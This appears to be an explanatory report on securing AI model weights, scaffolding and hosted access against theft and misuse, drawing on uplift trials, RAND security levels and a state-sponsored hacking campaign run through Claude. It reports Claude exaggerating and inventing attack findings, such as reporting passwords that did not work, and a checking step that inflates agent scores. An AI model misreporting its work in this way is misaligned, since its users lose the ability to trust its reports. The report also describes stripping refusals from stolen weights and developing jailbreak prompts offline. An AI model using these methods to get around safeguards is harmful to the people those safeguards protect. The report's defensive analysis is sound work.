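This advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

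Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

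This trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Current models are much stronger, and people have had more practice with them.

The participants' difficulties suggest where tools might help. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues say newer biology systems with specialist training make fewer such errors. They warn against applying their results to AI with additional scaffolding and tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. Manual skill is harder to get from software. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique.

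The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing 4.16 with 1.4 doesn't show how much working in a laboratory reduces the benefit of AI. But both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial had a fully equipped laboratory, and about 95% of the people with AI still failed. In 2025, neither a capable model nor good equipment made up for a novice's lack of practical experience.

### Who can withhold computing and tools

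A hosted model's provider can limit how many tokens each customer uses, but under the logarithmic rule, moderate limits have little effect. In the earlier example, halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens lowers the success rate from 30% to about 25%, and even a 90% cut leaves it at about 12%. A strict limit could do more against a long attack like The Last Ones, which no model finished on a small budget. However, an attacker could save the agent's notes and continue from another account.

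Spending alone is unlikely to reveal an attacker. AISI calculates that a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the average of a few runs doesn't show how far the best of 70 would get.

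With open weights, the developer can't withhold computing, since people can run copies on their own systems. A cloud company can still refuse to rent chips to a customer, but it first has to learn what the customer is doing, and it has no control over someone who owns the chips. Wei and colleagues' attacker needed less than $36 of rented computing to improve an agent substantially, which would hardly stand out among ordinary customers' bills.

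Control over specialist tools depends on how they are distributed. Nobody can recall a program or database that people have already downloaded. A supplier that runs its tool as an online service can check customers and refuse requests, which gives it some of the control that the provider of a hosted model has. This control has little effect if a free program does the same job.

Laboratories and materials are easier to withhold because they are physical. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the researchers bought the supplies and set up the laboratory for the participants. A novice working alone would need the cooperation of equipment sellers, material suppliers or the staff of an existing laboratory, and any of them could refuse even if the novice had the best model and scaffolding.

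## How easily scaffolding is copied or rebuilt

Keeping scaffolding secret helps only if outsiders can't easily copy it or build something nearly as good.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic normally ships the program in minified form, which strips out comments and shortens names. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that connects minified code to the original. The map pointed to an archive that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

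Anthropic called the leak of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the leak exposed no model weights and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

People copied the code to GitHub, a code-sharing site, within hours. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports more than 8,100 takedown requests, but this isn't a count of copies, because Anthropic's notice named a repository linked to the company's own public one and so reached many projects by mistake. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*, Anthropic then limited the request to one repository and 96 copies.

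*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic's takedown requests removed direct copies but not the AI-made rewrites that programmers published within 48 hours. One rewrite, Claw Code, collected about 100,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within days, according to Barbaste and colleagues, though stars measure interest rather than how well a program works. Copyright may be a weak defence in any case, because it requires a human author and Claude Code's creator has said that Claude Code writes all of its own code.

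It is less clear what the leak let anyone do that they couldn't do before. InfoQ quotes a sceptic who points out that the prompts were already readable in the program and the minified code had always been available. But the leaked version was much easier to understand, because it kept the original names, comments and file structure. It showed how Claude Code coordinates parallel agents, stores memories and controls about 40 tools. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that it contained dozens of seemingly complete features that Anthropic hadn't released, so competitors could see some of Anthropic's plans early.

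Attackers could also study Claude Code's defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. That might help them subvert other people's agents, but it wouldn't make their own agents more capable.

No known test has measured whether the leak improved other agents. The closest evidence is from Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026. In that time, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks (points where users can attach their own commands) and gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. But users write hooks themselves, so OpenAI could have learned the names without the leak. The April code also dates from after the leak, so the comparison can't show what the leak changed.

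For software repair, any gain was probably small. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on hard tasks in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, which was already free. People who want to use Claude Code's scaffolding with a different model may not need the source code either. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers run it with cheaper models, including OpenAI's.

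### Free and very small replacements

Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses, most of them open source, and found more than two dozen other coding harnesses that developers actively maintain. All eleven use handwritten loops and ordinary text search rather than depending on a general-purpose agent framework or a specialised index for searching code, so a programmer could build a replacement without any rare component. Their paper includes a 90-line harness that readers can copy and adapt.

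Small harnesses can also score well. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines, and in spring 2026 its developers reported a score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These scores come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they show that a strong model can solve most of these tasks with a core that small.

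Companies may publish less of their scaffolding in future. Google has replaced its open-source Gemini CLI with a closed program for ordinary customers, but the old version's licence allows people to keep using and changing the code they already have.

### Models that improve their own scaffolding

An attacker without good scaffolding can also have a model build it. In most experiments of this kind, including *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the agent that makes the edits runs in scaffolding that people designed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) instead had the agent run in the harness it was editing, which started as 49 lines with a short prompt, a command shell and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records and scores, and rewrote the harness, with no change to its weights.

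Xu then tested the harnesses on new tasks from the same benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had grown to 430 lines in the first of three runs. Over the three runs, its harness gained an average of about 5 points and matched Codex. GLM-5.3's harness gained about as much and matched Claude Code running GLM-5.3. The models had added ways to shorten long outputs, summarise old history and check finished work, although Xu hadn't suggested any of these in the instructions.

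Weaker models did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended with a lower score than it had with the original 49-line harness. An attacker with only a weak model may therefore need scaffolding from someone else. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the 49-line harness scored within about 5 points of Codex on average, so an attacker with a strong model would have gained little by matching Codex on these tasks.

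Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, found larger gains. Nine models each tried to improve a minimal harness for the same fixed model, and the researchers compared the results with a harness built by people:

| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
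| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 16.6 points of the 17.8-point gap between the minimal harness and the human-built one. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, closed just over half of it. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that respond strongly to better scaffolding, so the gains would be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks. The models also did their editing inside a well-equipped harness inspired by Claude Code.

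The self-editing agent in Fan and colleagues' *CyberEvolver* also improved on hacking tasks, which neither of those experiments covers. All of these methods need tasks with reliable scores. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new checking step can raise an agent's score by accepting incomplete solutions. An attacker who can't tell whether an attack has worked would have trouble spotting this mistake.

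### Copying skills from a hosted agent

A provider can keep its scaffolding on its own servers, but customers may still see some of what the agent does. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an ordinary customer could use what they see to reproduce a hosted agent's performance. Its method, CapaTheft, focuses on skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference material for one kind of task.

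A weaker agent given the skills of stronger hosted agents still solved far fewer tasks than they did. Four hosted agents solved an average of 76.1% of tasks with their skills. The weaker agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 21.1% without skills and 30.6% with the hosted agents' skills. One hosted agent ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same harness as the Qwen agent and solved 78.5%, so changing the model while keeping the harness and skills fixed made a difference of about 48 points. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the weaker agent failed even with the skills, so the typical difference would be smaller.

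CapaTheft compares a successful run by the hosted agent with the weaker agent's failures. A helper model then turns the important differences into more explicit instructions. In one task, a table left out repeated year labels. The hosted agent filled them in without being told to, while the weaker agent misaligned the data until its skill included that step. The weaker agent's weights never change, unlike in distillation, which trains one model on another's output.

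Lyu and colleagues used two measures. The instance pass rate is the share of attempts on new examples that succeed. The capability recovery rate is the share of the original gap between the two agents that the copying closes:

recovery rate = (pass rate after copying − pass rate without skills) ÷ (hosted agent's pass rate − pass rate without skills)

When the Qwen agent copied Codex running GPT-5.5, its pass rate rose from 21.1% to 72.8%. Codex scored 80.4%, so copying closed about 87% of the gap between them (the recovery rate), calculated as (72.8 − 21.1) ÷ (80.4 − 21.1).

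Across eight pairs of hosted and weaker agents, pass rates after copying were between 71% and 84%, and recovery rates were between 85% and 108%. A recovery rate above 100% means the weaker agent outperformed the hosted one, which happened in five pairs. For each of 20 kinds of task, CapaTheft learned from one example, and Lyu and colleagues tested the result on 29 others. Copying took about an hour per kind of task and cost about $6 in fees for the helper model.

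This is good evidence that a provider can't easily keep a well-defined procedure secret from its customers. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended work such as breaking into a network, because the 29 test examples were variations on the original one and none of the 20 kinds of task was a cyberattack.

The helper model also contributed to the improvement. On five difficult kinds of task, the Qwen agent's pass rate was 7% without skills. It rose to 43% when the helper received only the agent's failures, and to 71% when it also received a successful run by the hosted agent.

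Hiding details of the hosted agent's runs was the most effective of four defences, but it only reduced the weaker agent's pass rate from 79% to 68% in a test on five kinds of task. Hiding these details also makes the agent's work harder for honest customers to check.

### What outsiders may struggle to rebuild

Claude Code is hard to keep secret because it runs on customers' machines, and the procedures that CapaTheft copied were hard to keep secret because a program could check their results. Scaffolding that stays on a company's servers and contains specialist knowledge may be harder to replace.

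The office tasks in *Evo-Bench* give some support for this. GPT-5.6 Sol closed only 3.2 points of the 5.5-point gap there, and Huang and colleagues think this is because office work needs very specific procedures. Security work may be similar, since AISLE's full system found flaws in OpenSSL that its simple scanner mostly missed.

A company may also be able to tune its checks using years of confirmed flaws and failed attempts, which an outsider would have to collect from scratch. It isn't clear how much this helps, because *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that larger collections of practice tasks don't consistently produce better harnesses.

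Weights stolen without the matching scaffolding may also perform somewhat worse. In one study that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises, improving the model and harness together added 4.7% to the gain from improving the harness alone. But this performance loss gives little protection if the developer also ships that scaffolding to customers. A thief with a strong model could also have it build its own scaffolding, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Xu's experiment.

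### RAND's framework for protecting know-how

If some scaffolding is worth keeping secret, a developer needs to know what that would take. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers scaffolding and other AI know-how under the name "algorithmic insights".

The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain such knowledge, in nine categories. Most of the vectors also appear in RAND's earlier report on weights. Six are specific to know-how: drawing it out of staff in conversation, learning it from former employees, reading it over someone's shoulder, surveilling the organisation from outside, surveilling it from inside, and planting training data that makes a model leak it. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit stolen passwords or badly configured systems. The Claude Code leak started with such a configuration mistake.

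The report then sets out five security levels, each of which includes the measures below it:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on important devices |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
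| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities; government-style vetting; no remote work |

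Know-how spreads through code, documents and people, so a developer can't lock it away the way it can lock away files. Level 2 of RAND's scheme for securing weights has developers keep them only on servers, not laptops, which removes many routes of attack. Since no equivalent rule is practical for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing it into compartments, which limits how much any one person or system can reveal.

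The framework suits scaffolding that a company keeps to itself, such as a private bug-finding system. Measures at levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice and cost little. Some level 3 measures, such as checking software from outside suppliers, also make tampering harder.

Other scaffolding fits the framework badly. Compartments can't keep a program secret from customers who have it on their own machines. The framework also covers tampering only when it relates to theft, although altered scaffolding can make an agent act against its user's interests. A company could meet level 5 and still ship a coding agent that follows instructions in a malicious project file.

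Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which know-how deserves protection. One consideration is how long the know-how will stay valuable, which depends partly on how soon somebody else will discover it. For general-purpose scaffolding that could be very soon, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed only five rounds of editing to match Codex. The restrictions at levels 4 and 5 would be hard to justify for scaffolding that is so easy to replace, though they might make sense for a specialist system that nobody has reproduced. A developer can also set different levels for different assets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

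## What stolen weights give an attacker and what guarding them takes

Most scaffolding is cheap to rebuild, but anyone who wants a frontier model's weights without copying them has to train a comparable model. A thief avoids the training costs, which RAND's 2024 report on securing weights cites as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND also points to the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024, and considers at least one of them to have been among the best models then available.

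### What a thief gains

The provider of a hosted model runs many of its safeguards as separate programs on its own servers. These programs scan requests and replies, block some and flag others for review. A thief who has the weights can run the model without these programs. Nobody else sees the thief's requests, and the provider has no account to close or token limit to enforce.

Developers also build safeguards into the weights themselves by training models to refuse dangerous requests. A customer has to find a way around these refusals, but a thief can remove them by training the model further on examples of complying with such requests. This takes far less computing than the original training. The thief can also train the model for a particular job, as the attacker in Wei and colleagues' paper tried to do with 33 examples.

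Theft can also make the developer's hosted copy less secure. A thief can use the stolen weights to find prompts that get past the model's refusals without being monitored, then try them on the hosted version.

The developer can't undo the theft of its weights. It can change its passwords and repair the flaw that let the thief in, but the stolen copy will still work, and the thief can sell or publish it. The Decoder quotes AISI's description of open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", which would apply equally to stolen weights published online.

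How much an attacker gains from stolen weights depends on what an ordinary account would have allowed. If the provider would have answered the same requests, a stolen copy adds little except privacy. A copy is worth most to attackers whose requests the provider would block or report, and to those the provider would never accept as customers.

### What a thief still needs

Besides the weights, a thief needs the model's architecture and chips to run the model on. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and more employees have to know it. RAND notes that a thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

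The thief also needs software that spreads a large model across many chips. Free programs do this for open-weight models, and an experienced team could probably adapt one to an unfamiliar architecture. The thief can download scaffolding such as Cochise or mini-SWE-agent.

The hardware is easiest to estimate from a model whose size is public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists Amazon's open-weight Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses about 55 billion for each token. The size of the file depends on how precisely it stores each number:

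file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, Ergo takes up 2.2 terabytes. Rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits makes the file smaller but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The whole file has to fit in the chips' memory even though each token uses only a twentieth of it, because different tokens use different weights. The estimates below add 20% for the text the model is working on and are for Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

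| Bits per weight | File size | Memory needed | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 TB | 2.64 TB | 33 |
| 8 | 1.1 TB | 1.32 TB | 17 |
| 4 | 0.55 TB | 0.66 TB | 9 |

Wei and colleagues' attacker paid less than $36 for eight hours on one H100, or under $4.50 an hour. At $4.50 an hour each, 17 chips would cost about $77 an hour, or $1,840 a day. A criminal group could afford this for a short campaign, and the cloud company would see the group as just another customer running a large open-weight model. But one copy of the model can serve only a limited number of agents at once, so a search on the scale of Anthropic's 1,000 runs on OpenBSD would need more chips or more time. A private frontier model could also be much larger than Ergo.

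The hardware needed to run a stolen model is a real obstacle for an amateur, a moderate expense for organised criminals and a trivial one for a government. Its cost is a much weaker barrier to using stolen weights than the cost of training is to building a comparable model.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

To find out how someone might steal weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It identified 38 attack vectors, including stolen passwords, flaws in ordinary software, tampered equipment and bribed staff. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if several experts said attackers had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it a likely development.

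An attacker needs only one attack vector to work, so excellent defences against some vectors help a developer little if it neglects the rest. RAND therefore groups its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop. The levels use the same classes of attacker as RAND's later framework for know-how.

SL1 covers the basics, such as controlling who can log in and installing security updates promptly. SL2, which should stop a single professional attacker, adds the rule that weights are kept only on servers, so a stolen laptop or an infected home computer can't contain a copy.

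SL3 has to withstand a criminal group or a dishonest employee, so it also restricts people with good reasons to use the model. Researchers can prompt the model or run approved experiments on it only through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. They lose some flexibility, but a stolen password no longer gives direct access to the weights.

SL4 is meant to defend against standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 against their top-priority ones. These attackers may be able to take over the computer that runs the model or tamper with hardware before it arrives. Defenses at these levels include chips that keep the weights encrypted so the rest of the machine can't read them, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and completely isolated networks.

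When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company could reach SL2 by thoroughly applying good commercial practice, but to reach SL5 it would have to work more like an intelligence agency.

### What the SL5 standard adds

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific requirements. They work with a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

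The design starts with a network isolated from all outside networks, which the developer would use for research, training and internal use of its models. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the only systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. A physical bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave, so larger transfers must go out on encrypted storage devices.

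The bandwidth limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails. It relies on the size of the weights. An intruder sending out the 1.1-terabyte version of Ergo would need less than two and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but 102 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. The limit can't protect scaffolding, because the files are too small. The source code of Claude Code, at roughly 40 bytes for each of its 512,000 lines, would pass through the slower connection in under three minutes.

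The physical requirements resemble those for rooms that hold government secrets. The walls block radio signals, windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and nobody may use a wireless device. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one specially vetted custodian must also help approve any operation on the weights.

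Beyond the weight theft that RAND focuses on, Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the inputs an attacker could use to corrupt a model, the outputs an attacker could use to imitate it, and research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. Valuable private scaffolding might count as such software, but the strictest controls apply to the weights.

All of this would slow a developer down. Programmers couldn't write and test code interactively inside an enclave, so a small fix that now takes minutes might have to wait for testing and a signature. To reduce the delay, the draft allows quick experiments on the wider isolated network, including experiments that AI models write and run in confined environments.

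The bandwidth limit could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange far more data than it would allow. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could instead carry updates between sites once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough to make couriers unnecessary.

The isolated network also couldn't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. To sell access to that model, a company would have to keep another copy on internet-connected servers, where a thief could try to steal it.

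Some of the requirements depend on hardware and methods that don't exist yet. The isolation features on Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor, so they don't meet the standard, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. There is no reliable way to detect training data that a skilled adversary has poisoned. It's also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

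### What developers have committed to

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of measures against misuse and another against theft of the weights. The measures against theft include a limit on outbound traffic, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

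In October 2024, Anthropic published more detailed plans for ASL-3 security. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval before receiving temporary access. Fake weight files would help reveal intruders. Anthropic later excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, so its scope is narrower than that of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

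The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for more dangerous models, such as those that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers stop to add protections while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. For now, it promises to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

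The policy's list of thresholds and protections mentions both theft and unauthorised modification of weights, but not scaffolding. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap likewise sets a goal of preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. The 2024 plans also restricted access to training techniques and settings, so Anthropic protects some know-how as well as weights.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has its own scale. It requires security controls for models with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattack. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises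 to halt development until it has specified stronger controls. Both frameworks treat scaffolding as a tool for testing a model's full abilities, and neither sets a security level for it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The delay was mainly meant to better secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident prompted the decision. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which is a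 lot to give up voluntarily, although some of the delay was for alignment work rather than security.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The main objection to spending so much on secrecy is that an attacker can wait a few months and download an open-weight model that is just as good. Raschka measures this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

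The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

In cybersecurity the gap seems to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, compared GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model, with earlier closed models. AISI had put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have changed the gap much. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three new simulated networks, the Kimi model roughly matched a closed model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out in November.

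These estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions. An attacker's targets are more like a private test, so the longer estimates may be more relevant.

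Even with this lag, the models anyone can download are already dangerous, and an attacker who needs only their capabilities has no reason to steal weights. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation.

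### What a short lag does to the value of secrecy

Stolen weights give an attacker an advantage only until an equally good open-weight model appears. For a single theft, this leaves:

months of advantage = lag − months since the model's release

With a lag of 6.5 months, a thief who copies the weights on release day has 6.5 months to use them before everyone else catches up. A thief who gets them four months after release has 2.5 months, and one who takes eight months gains nothing. If the lag fell to three months, the release-day thief would have three months and the other two would gain nothing. If every month of advantage does equal harm, halving the lag halves the harm from a release-day theft.

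This calculation starts from public release, but developers often have a model for some time before they release it. Someone who copies the weights two months before release gets a lead of 8.5 months over open-weight models instead of 6.5. An intruder who stays hidden in the developer's network can also copy each new model. A government with that kind of access would keep its lead for as long as the access lasted, though the lead would be smaller if the lag between closed and open-weight models were short.

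Models can also become much more capable in a few months. In the July 2026 tests by AISI and CAISI, the most capable American models got much further than Kimi K3, both in the simulated network attack and in exploiting browser flaws. Some of the harm from a few months' use would be permanent, because data theft can't be undone and an attacker who breaks into a network early can leave a way back in.

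The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, who could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a comparable model. If someone had stolen the weights in the first week, attackers could have searched the same software at the same time. AISI similarly notes that the gap gives advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards.

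A state might also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, which is the threat that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues. The models it built with that help would still be ahead of open-weight models after those had caught up with the stolen one.

The objection is strongest for older models. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model once its weights are public, and there is similarly little value in securing a private model once a freely available one outperforms it. A developer could move such a private model to cheaper, less restrictive protection if its weights don't reveal an architecture that newer models still use.

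## Controlling who can use a hosted model and what its agents can touch

An attacker may not need to steal anything to use a frontier model. Anyone with an account can connect a hosted model to their own scaffolding, and the model runs on the provider's hardware. To defend against such attackers, the provider has to decide who gets access and detect misuse quickly.

### A spying campaign run through Claude accounts

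In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

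The group built a framework around Claude Code that tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. Most of the hacking tools were free and standard, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group did most of its own programming to connect these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software.

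Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

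That estimate is hard to check. Anthropic based it on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation, name the victims or publish technical traces that would help other defenders look for the same group. Ars Technica reported that outside researchers doubted the figure, partly because honest security workers were getting much less out of the same models. Anthropic also says Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The estimate may also leave out work the group did without Claude, which Anthropic couldn't see.

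The exact share matters little for deciding what to guard. The group didn't steal any weights, and it wrote its own scaffolding on top of a public product, so perfect secrecy for both would not have prevented the campaign. Because Claude was hosted, Anthropic could ban the group's accounts, which it did over ten days. The bans came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. Anthropic also has evidence that the group gave other teams its access to some networks, which a ban can't undo.

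### Identity and purpose

A provider can start by checking customers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. OpenAI's programme for security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work.

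A company applying for access must describe itself and its intended use, and the applicant must show government-issued identification. OpenAI's published contract allows only defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff. Customers may not share or resell their access and must report any suspected misuse. A version for government work rules out offensive operations.

OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse. A state agency could set up a convincing front company, and a criminal could take over an approved customer's account. To make account theft harder, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September 2026.

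Approved customers don't all get the same access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the separate safeguards that normally screen hacking requests, while Daybreak Red offers models with special training for security work. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

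| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access barely changed the result because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse such requests. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse them less often.

The two models differ much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns. The Red tier therefore mainly controls access to a model that seldom refuses. The low refusal rate also makes GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights an attractive target, since a thief wouldn't have to train the refusals out.

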